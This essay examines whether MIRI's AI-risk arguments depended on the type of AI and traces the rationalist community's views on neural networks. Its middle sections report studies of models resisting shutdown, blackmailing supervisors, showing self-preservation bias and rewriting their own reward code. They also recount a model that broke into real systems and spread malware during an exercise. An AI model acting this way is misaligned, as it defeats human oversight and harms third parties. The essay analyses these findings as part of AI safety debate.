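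Sabien wrote that for as long as he had known Yudkowsky's work, Yudkowsky had been fairly agnostic about how people would build general AI. Yudkowsky made tentative guesses about which methods would work, and some were wrong, but the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning "was never a crux". Sabien argued that a system capable enough to end all wars or invent treatments for aging would be very hard to make safe however people built it, because there are far more ways to build one that does not care about people than one that does. Yudkowsky had been arguing that the problem would be hard even if builders thoroughly understood the machine's parts, and in Sabien's account deep learning made it worse because builders did not understand the machine it gave them.

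Sabien, borrowing a comparison from Yudkowsky, said it is hard to guess what the board will look like in the middle of a game against Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any person, but easy to predict who will win. He also complained that people mistake MIRI's arguments for forecasts. For example, MIRI had argued that a sufficiently capable AI could escape even if its makers kept it off the internet and let only a few trusted people talk to it. Laboratories then connected their models to the internet, and some people concluded that MIRI had been wrong.

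A rough count supports Yudkowsky on one point, that his case for danger did not rest on deep learning. In another LessWrong argument, someone searched Arbital, the website where he had explained much of his thinking about alignment in the 2010s. The search returned two results for "deep learning" and five pages of results for "utility function", a mathematical description of a goal. But critics can cite the same count as a sign of how little his case drew on the systems people were building.

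A forum user objected that Sabien was defending a milder claim than the one in the book MIRI had just published. The user thought it reasonable to say that very capable AI will be hard to make safe, but the book argues that building it will almost certainly kill everyone. The user argued that an AI might be unsafe without killing everybody, win and then make a deal with people, or work as a tool with no aims of its own. Ruling these out takes evidence about how real AI systems work, so the technology does matter for the stronger claim. Sabien denied that the two positions conflicted. He warned against relying on what one can imagine, and said that much of MIRI's work consists of finding out where such scenarios fail. He added that events were confirming MIRI's predictions about systems at the current level, including deception, hacking and goals that differ from what their makers intended.

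Those confirmations are worth something, but they are in tension with the chess comparison. If the middle of the game is too hard to predict, critics can't blame MIRI for surprises there, but MIRI also can't claim much credit when events match its expectations. *Concrete Problems* also listed some of the behavior, based on reasoning about ordinary machine learning.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter is the best test of Sabien's defense, because he wrote it long before anyone was asking him to explain deep learning. It supports Sabien on danger, since Yudkowsky's nightmare was that opaque methods would succeed. But he also rejected neural networks as material for Friendly AI because they were opaque. The type of AI therefore made little difference to whether to worry, but nearly all the difference to what to work on.

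Sabien's own account allows for this. He wrote that in Yudkowsky's view the method made no difference to how things would end, unless a particular design "might make reliable alignment possible at all". MIRI's research depended on that exception. Soares gave the opacity of present-day systems as the reason for not working on them in 2018, and Bensinger described the private program as a search for something easier to align. The chess comparison fails here too, because a player deciding which defense to prepare has to consider the middle of the game, even if a spectator who only wants to know who will win can ignore it.

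Sabien could answer that if no kind of AI can be made safe in time, it did not matter which kind MIRI studied. MIRI's leaders now believe something close to this. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted", which restates the 2008 complaint about opacity more plainly, and they conclude from it that governments should stop AI development altogether. But MIRI did not choose its research on the basis of that belief. From 2017 to 2020 it looked for a more transparent kind of AI because its leaders thought finding one might save the world.

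## How well the older ideas describe neural networks

If MIRI's case never depended on the kind of AI, its ideas should fit neural networks as well as they fit the agents its researchers imagined. For years nobody could test this properly, because no network did much planning. By 2025 companies were selling models that wrote code, used tools and worked alone for hours, and researchers had begun to test the old predictions on them.

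In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 such studies on whether each experiment measured the right thing, covered enough of it and would carry over to real use. They rated the evidence for self-preservation, reward hacking and learned goals that differ from the intended ones as "weakly plausible", meaning that the studies point toward the behavior but rely mostly on artificial situations. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the chance that the danger is real. The review covers systems released up to mid-2025, and some of the most important evidence is newer.

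### Avoiding shutdown

An agent cannot achieve its goal if it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on. The same goals also give it a reason to acquire money, computing power and anything else useful for many purposes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence in 2012, and MIRI's work on the shutdown button started from it.

In 2025 Anthropic gave AI models access to the email of a made-up company. The emails showed that a supervisor who was having an affair planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs. Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in similar scenarios and found that they sometimes chose blackmail or corporate espionage when it served their goals. The models acknowledged the ethical problem in their reasoning but went ahead. However, the scenarios left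 them almost no harmless way to pursue their goals, and Uuk and colleagues point out that some models reasoned about the good of the company rather than their own survival.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, ran a simpler test. They gave 13 models a series of math problems and, partway through, warned them that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the script in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the instructions told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2 percent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4.

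A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. It built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran each version 1,000 times and counted how often the model went straight to the shutdown. A model that paused to save its work first counted as resisting.

| What the instructions told the model | Went straight to shutdown |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no advance mention of a shutdown) | 7% |
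| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown matters more than any other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after handing in the answers | 100% |

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* concludes from this that conflicting instructions explain the behavior better than a drive to survive, though the test cannot rule out a weak drive. A perfect score in 1,000 runs also doesn't show that a model never resists, because a model that resisted once per 1,000 runs on average would have about a 37 percent chance of a perfect score. Yudkowsky's old complaint about relying on tests therefore applies to good results as much as to bad ones.

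In the discussion that followed, one critic argued that this is what instrumental convergence had always meant, since the model had a task, noticed that a shutdown would interrupt it, and acted to prevent that. The critic added that a clear instruction outweighed this reasoning without removing it, and that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance. Another commenter answered that the model was only pursuing the task in front of it, which was no evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself. The critic replied that there is no separate general tendency to look for, because a model only has to notice that staying on helps with more and more tasks.

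The critic describes the theory correctly, because the agent in MIRI's shutdown problem was also just trying to do its job. But MIRI's researchers struggled to remove the tendency to resist shutdown from their mathematical agents, while a couple of sentences of instruction removed it in this test. An AI that obeys the latest clear instruction differs from an agent that maximizes a fixed score.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preservation indirectly. The researchers showed 23 models the test scores of two AI systems, one in use and one slightly better, and asked whether to switch. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of systems twice, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the replacement. Opposing the switch in the first role and supporting it in the second counted as self-preservation.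 Thirteen of the models did this more than 40 percent of the time. Rates ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4, and they did not rise steadily with ability. Giving a model more time to reason usually lowered the rate. For one small model, Qwen3-8B, it fell from 85.6 to 41.6 percent.

These models may have been playing the part that the prompt gave them. Anthropic explained the blackmail in a similar way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs do in stories. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with no examples of an AI using tools on its own, so it relied on what it had learned from text. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the story gave the AI a different name. Fortune (2026)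 reports on University of California experiments in which models also acted to protect other models, which an AI's interest in its own survival doesn't easily explain. The researchers thought that the models might be copying human concern for others.

If models learned the behavior from stories, better examples should reduce it, and they did. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test.

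The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from a series of cybersecurity exercises in which Anthropic's models had to find hidden data on a simulated network. They were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the real internet, and in four incidents they broke into real systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed for an email account. When that failed, it found a free email service and used it to upload a malicious program to the public collection from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen computers installed the program, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

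In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic blamed the models' biased reasoning, which explained away evidence that the internet was real, and their recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the exercise. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases and no goal beyond the exercise. The assessment does not cover a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In other experiments, some models were willing to deceive the people overseeing them.

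Mythos 5 hunted for money and passwords in order to finish an unrelated puzzle, as instrumental convergence predicts. The episode is a small version of Yudkowsky's story about the AI and the Riemann hypothesis. But Mythos 5 had no goal beyond the puzzle, and when Anthropic replayed the episode, it stopped if given unmistakable evidence that the internet was real, though not if given weaker hints. In a simulated copy of the incident, it did something severely harmful in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

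Thorstad argues that none of this yet supports the conclusion that people could not switch off an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe. Staying on helps with almost any single goal, but an AI may have several. If one of them is human well-being, a looming catastrophe gives it a reason to accept a shutdown. Anyone who still expects it to resist has to show that training will produce AIs that lack such goals or have other goals that outweigh them.

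### Goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky's smiling-faces machine learned a goal that fit its makers' wishes only during training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which MIRI researchers helped write, explains how this could happen in a neural network. Training searches for weights that score well. Most of the networks it finds do not search for anything themselves. An image classifier, for example, just computes a label. But training could also produce a network that compares possible actions and picks the one that best serves some goal. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training procedure the base optimizer.

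Training can produce a system whose goal differs from the intended one. Suppose a robot is rewarded for reaching the exit in a building where the exit is always next to a green sign. A robot that wants to reach the exit and a robot that wants to reach green signs will score the same there. Testers could tell them apart only in a building where the sign and the exit are in different places. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) uses the term "inner alignment" for the problem of making the learned goal match the intended one.

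In reward hacking, the network does pursue what its makers measured, as with the boat that drove in circles for points, and this is easier to observe. In a 2024 experiment that Uuk and colleagues review, Carson Denison and other researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. A few models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in less than 1 percent of attempts, but further training against cheating did not eliminate it.

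There is less evidence for inner misalignment. Uuk and colleagues included only one study of it, and they suspected that its model was behaving inconsistently and had not learned a wrong goal. These experiments measured behavior, while the 2019 paper is about the mechanism behind it, and none of them found a mesa-optimizer in a network's weights.

Kutasov and colleagues came closer to testing the underlying worry, that training on good behavior can teach the wrong lesson. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down a chance to misbehave, in scenarios much like those of the blackmail test. The rate of misbehavior on three such tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. They then tried training on conversations less similar to the tests, in which the user, rather than the AI,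 faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This reduced misbehavior as much as a set of test-like examples 28 times as large, and the model also behaved better in a broader range of situations.

The first result is what someone worried about inner alignment would expect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a real example. Anthropic trained it on scenarios like the blackmail test, and afterward it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later models did in unfamiliar situations. The success of the advice conversations is harder to reconcile with the view that training can only teach an AI to pass its tests, though it doesn't show what a far more capable AI would learn from the same conversations.

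The older pessimism has held up well on one point, that even the company with the most access to a model may be unable to find the source of a fault. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. It found examples in the training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on. Its tests before release had not revealed anything so severe.

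### Knowing human values and acting on them

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued on LessWrong that language models had solved a problem MIRI used to consider very hard. Yudkowsky and others had written for years about how difficult it would be to state human values in a form a machine could use. By then anyone could describe a situation to GPT-4 and ask whether it was good, and the answer would usually be about as sensible as an ordinary person's. Barnett concluded that people now had a rough but usable way to specify human values, and that MIRI should have become more hopeful.

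MIRI's defenders answered that an AI can know human values without caring about them. They had always expected a superintelligence to understand people well, and thought the hard part was getting it to act on that understanding.

The record supports a good deal of this reply. In the 2013 meeting with Amodei and Steinhardt, Yudkowsky had said that the AI in his example would know the difference between smiles and happiness. But Barnett's criticism was about whether the AI's makers could state a goal safely, and he did not accuse MIRI of predicting an ignorant AI. Yudkowsky had called stating a goal safely the hardest problem in 2004, and Soares's 2015 diamond example depended on solving it too. A language model learns workable concepts of diamonds and kindness from text, without anyone having to define them. That part of MIRI's program therefore looks less necessary than it did.

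Yudkowsky's view has shifted too. In 2009 he argued that value is fragile, so an AI that shared almost all human values but lacked one, such as a dislike of boredom, might still create a worthless future. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, MIRI researcher Max Harms quotes a recent remark by Yudkowsky that IABIED, his book with Soares, does not press this thesis because current technology is too crude to get that close to human values. He now expects an AI to get a few parts of the goal roughly right in the situations it trained on, and to want something very different once it can reach situations far outside them.

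Experiments have confirmed that models can know a rule and break it, as the blackmailing models did. Another model, Claude Fable 5, reasoned its way into fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. Training seems to narrow this gap between knowing a rule and following it. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The researchers warn that a model might learn to recite such a document without absorbing it, which is a measurable version of Yudkowsky's objection.

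### Consistent preferences

MIRI's mathematicians mostly studied agents that always choose the action with the highest expected score. The usual argument that advanced AI would come to resemble them starts with an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap one for another that it prefers. Anyone can keep trading it around this circle and collecting its money. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions, including having no such circles, behaves as if it were maximizing the average value of some number, called utility. The argument concluded that an AI clever enough to avoid obvious losses would therefore be a maximizer.

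Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, objected in 2018 that a theorem showing that consistent agents maximize expected utility implies almost nothing about how they behave. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history in which it twitches as it does and 0 to every other history, yet it is no danger to anyone. To get from the theorem to an AI that gathers power, one has to assume that the AI's utility depends on the state of the world and not on its own movements. That may well be true of AIs that people train to get things done. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that training a mind to succeed amounts to training it to want things, but this is a claim about training, which no theorem about consistency can establish.

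The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged another step in 2023. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that an agent can rank any two options, or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose instead that an agent prefers $100 to $90 but has no view on how either compares with a certain painting. It might swap $100 for the painting and then the painting for $90, losing $10. Defenders of the argument took this to show that a sensible agent must be able to rank everything. Thornley pointed out that the agent can protect itself by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. It would then keep the painting, and nobody could exploit it even though it has no utility function.

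This matters for shutdown, where Thornley proved a theorem that Thorstad sets out. Suppose an agent faces an outcome P if somebody presses the button and U if nobody does. If it leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is g. It can also interfere and lower the chance to f. Its choice is then between

gP + (1 − g)U and fP + (1 − f)U, where f < g.

If the agent prefers U to P, it interferes, because the second mixture contains more of U. If it prefers P, it will try to get somebody to press the button. Thornley needs only modest assumptions about the agent's preferences, and no numerical scores. He proposes building an agent that has no preference between a shorter run and a longer one, and that compares only runs of the same length. Under the theorem, such an agent has no reason to influence whether the button is pressed.

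Thorstad thinks that solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance too much. He also questions an assumption of Thornley's theorem, that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it has tampered with the button. He gives the example of a dog that generally prefers to eat something disgusting, but prefers to drop it when its owner asks. Language models that obey a clear instruction to shut down behave rather like this dog.

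*Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper from the Center for AI Safety and university researchers, is the main evidence for the older picture of AI as a consistent agent. The paper repeatedly asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes, then checked whether a single scale of values could account for the choices. The larger the model, the better a single scale fit. If this trend continues, the consistent agent could be a fair approximation of future systems, though nobody designed them to be one. But answering questions about imaginary outcomes is still different from pursuing a goal over weeks of work.

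The upgrade experiment shows how hard the idea is to apply. Migliarini and colleagues regard a model as irrational if its advice changes with its role. But a model that wanted "the system I am now" to stay in use would give exactly those answers and still be consistent. This is Shah's objection that almost any behavior can be called consistent if the goal is described freely enough, so the description helps only if it predicts something new. Instructions and assigned roles predicted the behavior of 2025 models better than any fixed goal did. That counts against the usefulness of the mathematics in MIRI's agenda more than against MIRI's warnings about AI.

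### A small team and an ordinary computer

The old idea that a few brilliant people could build advanced AI on modest hardware has fared worst. Collier notes that the most advanced training runs use tens of thousands of specialized chips, and that progress has followed fairly predictable scaling laws, which are formulas that describe how a network's errors decline as its size, data and computing power grow. Yudkowsky had also expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's in almost no time, but Collier observes that it has spent years in between.

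She adds that MIRI's argument still implies that computing power hardly matters, since an AI could improve its own code. Harms replies that he has never heard Yudkowsky or anybody else seriously suggest this. He is right about current views. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call for international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the best chips of 2024, worth over $200,000, which would be pointless if chips did not matter. But in 2011 Yudkowsky expected the first real AI to run on one ordinary processor, so the attitude Collier describes did exist.

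The idea behind the seed AI has done much better. By 2026 AI systems were doing a good deal of the work of AI research. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude wrote the ethical dilemmas, criticized and rewrote them, drafted the advice, and revised it to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without that last revision, the resulting model's rate of misbehavior rose from about 1 to 19 percent. Claude also read 9.2 million records of earlier tests for Anthropic's investigation of the break-ins, more than any human team could have read in the time.

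Yudkowsky was therefore right that AI would improve AI, and right to think this important when few others did. But the process looks more like Hanson's account. Large rival companies with enormous amounts of hardware each use one generation of their tools to make the next. Nobody has yet seen a program in a small, isolated project race ahead by rewriting itself. We can't tell from the old essays whether the process will now speed up sharply.

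### Collier, Harms and the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brings the older ideas together for readers new to them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to pursue goals that nobody intended, because AIs are grown rather than designed, much as evolution left humans with a taste for ice cream. In their view, a superintelligence with equally odd goals would have no use for people and would defeat them, leaving nobody alive to learn from the mistake.

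Collier bases her complaint that this conclusion outlived the old technology partly on the book's claim that AIs are likely to have alien values because they are grown. Yudkowsky expected the same result in 2006, when he assumed that people would build AI by hand, so the fact that AIs are grown can't add much support to the argument. Collier thinks that growing an AI from human writing should, if anything, make its motives more familiar. She gives the example of chatbots that flatter their users, which do harm for the ordinary reason that flattery keeps people coming back. She also says that Yudkowsky and Soares use facts about present systems when these support their case and rely on pure reasoning when they don't.

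Like Sabien, Harms holds that the AI's design was never decisive. He says the book discusses language models because readers know them, because they show how little anyone understands about the inside of an AI, and because companies are building them. He also disputes Collier's claim that the old argument was about an AI's values changing suddenly as it improved itself. He does not remember Yudkowsky ever thinking that putting the right values in by hand would be easy and that the only difficulty would be keeping them. Yudkowsky's 2004 division of the problem supports Harms's account.

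Collier and Harms disagree mainly over whether humanity gets only one attempt. Collier thinks this follows only if AI leaps from harmless to unstoppable, and that if it improves step by step, people can study each generation and use what they learn on the next. Harms compares the situation to an asteroid on its way to Earth. Engineers may know a great deal about spacecraft from earlier missions, but they still have one chance to deflect it. He thinks work on today's models is useful but not enough.

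In the comments, Collier admitted that she had been careless in treating a runaway intelligence explosion as central to the book, but she stood by a narrower claim about its story of an AI called Sable. Sable thinks for sixteen hours one night, works out how to escape its makers and goes on to take over the world. Collier sees this as a sharp break with earlier systems, and she says the book's argument depends on it because otherwise the methods that contained earlier models might also contain Sable. Another commenter objected that current models already have the kind of thoughts Sable has, and that Sable is simply better at acting on them. In a review for Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) raises the same difficulty as Collier, asking why there should be a clear line between AIs weak enough to study and the first one strong enough to be fatal.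 He also notes that evolution had no engineer who could stop it, check the results and make changes.

The break-ins of 2026, which happened after this dispute, are the kind of evidence it lacked. They caused real harm, people survived to study them, and the next models did better, as a gradualist would hope. But that improvement was measured in simulations, and Anthropic says it is unsure how far those results carry over to the real world. So Harms could still be right to worry that the most important test will differ from all the earlier ones.

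An argument that ignores how AI works does not establish that everyone will die, and Collier's objection is strongest on this point. She wrote that she would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. Such an argument might support that title. The actual title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires showing that every possible method will fail, including methods that did not exist when Yudkowsky first reached his conclusion. Harms wrote that he and some others at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

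## Whether the rationalist community was the source of the assumptions

Gwern excused LessWrong users' low opinion of neural networks by pointing out that almost everybody shared it. If he is right, the community absorbed the mistakes of its time. Others think that habits peculiar to the institute and its readers caused the mistakes or made them harder to correct. Both explanations can be true, because the institute's doubts about neural networks and its belief that a few people could build a mind may have had different sources.

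### What AI researchers thought before 2012

Neural networks were out of fashion for most of the 2000s. In 2003 Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt of Microsoft Research wrote that networks had fallen out of favor over the previous five years. They added that in 2000 the organizers of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), a leading machine learning conference, had noticed that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted.

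Researchers had technical reasons to doubt neural networks. Jacob Cannell recalled in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) that networks trained by backpropagation worked on small problems but did not scale well, and that no theory suggested they ever would. Theorists also expected training to get stuck at poor settings of the weights. Even scientists who took the brain as their model relied little on learning. In the late 1990s, Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT built a model of vision called HMAX, whose designers fixed the arrangement of the layers and many of the features.

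Reinforcement learning did not impress people much either. Shane Legg (2009) wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from the year before he co-founded DeepMind, that many people had told him it had nothing to do with general AI. He also wrote that most of the general-AI researchers he knew kept general AI out of their papers for fear that colleagues would call them cranks.

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers about neural networks in those years, so the evidence is anecdotal. Cannell was also writing after deep learning had become dominant. But Simard and Legg wrote while neural networks were still unpopular, and their remarks fit what the Princeton student remembered of the 2008 course.

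The period explains Yudkowsky's low opinion of neural networks much better than it explains his idea that a small team in a basement could build general AI. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel thinks that Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate, with its emphasis on writing code and its indifference to computing power, also reflected the dominant AI methods of the time, which he calls closer to traditional programming than to machine learning. That isn't quite right, because by 2008 much of the field had turned to methods that learn from data, including the techniques that had displaced neural networks, such as support vector machines. Few mainstream researchers expected a program to rewrite its own code until it became a mind, or expected anyone to build general AI soon.

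Garfinkel points out that Hanson did not foresee deep learning either, although he had worked on AI and Bayesian statistics at Lockheed and NASA before he became an economist. This suggests that the mistake was easy to make, but it doesn't show that the mistake was unavoidable, and two people in the same circles came much closer to foreseeing deep learning.

### Legg and Cannell

Legg's post was an annual review of his own predictions. He thought 2025 was the most likely year for human-level AI, as he had been saying for a decade. The average of his estimates was 2028, and he gave a 90 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

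Legg began with hardware. He plotted the speed of the fastest computers over fifty years and predicted that the trend would reach about 10^18 calculations a second by 2020. A supercomputer first reached that speed on the standard test in 2022. Legg concluded that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. More power would help with that too, because researchers could test ideas faster and use less efficient algorithms. He had also read a paper in which graphics cards trained deep belief networks, which Hinton's group had introduced in 2006, about 100 times faster than ordinary processors.

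Legg also drew on neuroscientists' findings of signs that the brain uses temporal difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an animal or a program corrects its predictions of reward as new information arrives. He treated such findings as hints that the same methods could be part of a working design. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, was the hard part, and he doubted that neuroscientists would help much with it for at least five years. He guessed that within ten years deep belief networks or related methods would be good enough to take its place. Gwern's summary of Legg's reasons leaves out that Legg expected machine learning to supply this part.

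Carl Shulman, who was close to the institute, asked in the comments how Legg could be 90 percent confident when people with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg answered that he knew very few people who followed both neuroscience and computing trends and that they gave similar dates, though he admitted that his sample might be biased. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT researcher in cognitive science and AI, who disagreed strongly. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right." Shulman reasonably questioned the narrow range of dates, but he did not argue that the methods would fail.

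The community had several chances to hear this case. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports that Legg ended a talk to about 50 people in London on Halloween 2009 with a frightening vision of the early 2020s. Legg had won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian arm, and he spoke at the institute's Summit in August 2010. A blog post, *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), called his talk the most interesting there. In 2011, for LessWrong's *interview series on risks from ai*, he was asked whether people should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they tried to build it. Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem, since nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work. He thought some theoretical questions were worth considering, but expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding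 of the thing itself.

At the end of that year he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed. LessWrong readers later suggested that Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that could play games, caption pictures and control a robot arm, was roughly what he had described, though it came three years late.

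Cannell made his case on LessWrong, in a 2010 post titled *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*. He assumed that people would build AI on a design loosely inspired by the brain, perhaps between 2020 and 2030. He proposed raising a community of such AIs in a simulated world that they would take for the real one, while their operators monitored their thoughts. Readers voted the post down. One told him that he had not been on the site long enough to know which ideas had "fatal flaws", and asked whether a group of ten-year-olds could fool a brilliant adult in the same way. Cannell replied that he had read the site for a long time before joining, and complained about the holier-than-thou attitude.

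The critics in this exchange mostly objected to the simulated prison. Few disputed that a brain-like design might work, so the exchange is less of a rejection of the right answer by the community than it looks.

In a 2015 article, Cannell traced LessWrong's picture of the mind to evolutionary psychology, especially to Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who described the mind as a "crowded zoo" of specialized programs, each shaped by evolution for one task. An engineer who believes this will expect to have to design many parts. Yudkowsky's 2002 theory, in which intelligence needs many specialized parts working together, fits this view well. Cannell argued instead that evolution supplied a general learning procedure, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and that the mind learns the rest from experience.

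Cannell's best evidence was an experiment published in *Nature* in 2000. Researchers rerouted the nerves from young ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed the edge-detecting features typical of the visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as normal. In a 2011 study, blind people who find their way by listening to the echoes of their own clicks processed the echoes largely in regions that sighted people use for vision. If the function of a piece of cortex is determined by its input, the genome cannot specify much of that function. Cannell concluded that the training data matter most, that networks with about as many connections as a brain might match it, and that people would control such a system mainly by controlling its training.

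A commenter objected that the same functions appear in the same places in nearly everyone's brain, and that damage to a particular spot can take away one ability, such as recognizing faces. The commenter added that nobody had shown that brains use anything like backpropagation, and that deep learning needed far more examples than a person does. Cannell answered that injuries could not settle the matter, because damage to hardware also destroys the software stored on it. The commenter's points about the brain were reasonable, but they were weaker as doubts about AI, because a network does not have to resemble a brain to work.

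The ferret result was published two years before Yudkowsky's theory, so contrary evidence was available. But the view Cannell blamed was respectable in academia, and he wrote that it had influenced AI research generally in the 1990s and 2000s. On his account, LessWrong's mistake came partly from academic researchers.

### Deference to Yudkowsky

Garfinkel's 2022 essay is the best-known argument that the community relied too heavily on Yudkowsky. He wrote it after Yudkowsky announced that humanity would almost certainly lose to misaligned AI and could only try to "die with dignity". Garfinkel thought that newer members were taking this estimate on trust, either from Yudkowsky or from others who had taken it from him. He countered it with a list of Yudkowsky's dramatic forecasts that had failed or gone well beyond the evidence, starting with the fear of nanotechnology behind the 1999 plan.

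Some readers defended Yudkowsky. One objected that he had published hundreds of thousands of words of argument over the years before the announcement, so his arguments might have convinced people. Another thought the nanotechnology forecast was no worse than a silly high school essay. Garfinkel replied that few people of that age start an organization and spend years on such a forecast.

He also wrote a list of his own mistakes:

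- He had concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers, but had barely tried to balance the bad forecasts against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject.
- He had not explained how he chose his examples. They were the ones that came to mind when he looked for the belief that had driven Yudkowsky's work at each stage.
- He should have said more clearly that his complaint about a sudden AI takeoff concerned how confident anyone could reasonably have been in the 2000s.
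- Comments from Rohin Shah and another reader had made him doubt his criticism of Yudkowsky's argument from consistent preferences, and he thought he might remove it.

He stood by the claim that Yudkowsky is biased toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also argued that the first people to take up an idea are not always its most reliable judges, since they may have accepted it before there was enough evidence or grown attached to it.

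But Garfinkel wrote about estimates of risk, and did not try to show that readers got their opinion of neural networks from Yudkowsky. That would be hard to show, because a reader who had never heard of Yudkowsky would probably have picked up the same opinion from a textbook. Deference is easier to detect where Yudkowsky disagreed with the profession, as he did about self-rewriting programs and small teams. Even there, the community produced plenty of open dissent. Hanson argued with Yudkowsky on their shared blog, Christiano co-wrote papers with him while disagreeing about strategy, and Wei Dai attacked the institute's central plan on its own discussion site.

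### Reading, arguing and publishing

Members of the community may have learned AI from one another's essays instead of from the technical literature. The 2010 reply to Cannell is decent evidence of this, because the person replying treated old LessWrong discussions as the place to find out which ideas had already failed. Gwern credits his earlier recognition of deep learning to following its papers more closely than Yudkowsky did.

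More reading would not have helped everyone, though. Garfinkel had learned about probability theory, Bayesian reasoning and research on cognitive biases from college courses and ordinary books before he came across the community. Reading a standard AI textbook in 2008 would have reinforced a low opinion of neural networks. Only specialists were more hopeful. In 2009, Legg was recommending Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's papers, along with Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, to anyone who asked in his comments.

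Ngo made a different complaint in 2026, writing that rationalists had treated informal, abstract arguments about AI risk as "far more decisive than was warranted". He blamed a theory of knowledge that claimed to improve on ordinary science, and a strong emotional attachment to saving the world. Machine learning researchers were partly reacting to this when they dismissed the subject. But in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), Ngo also counts the push to engage with machine learning on its own terms, which he had once joined, as a significant mistake.

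The complaint fits the small-team scenario, which rested on analogies with chimpanzees and on the size of the genome. But Legg also argued informally, from a graph, some hints from neuroscience and a guess. He did better largely because his argument started from measurements that other people could check and extend every year.

MIRI's leaders knew that they were cut off from universities. According to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser told Karnofsky in October 2013 that technical research got much more traction with academics than the strategic writing that had taken up much of MIRI's earlier history. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a plan the institute had already drawn up, included asking university department heads how to run a research group and following their advice. In 2011, LessWrong's interviewer had put his questions to more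 than two dozen people, including well-known AI researchers such as Nils Nilsson and Hector Levesque.

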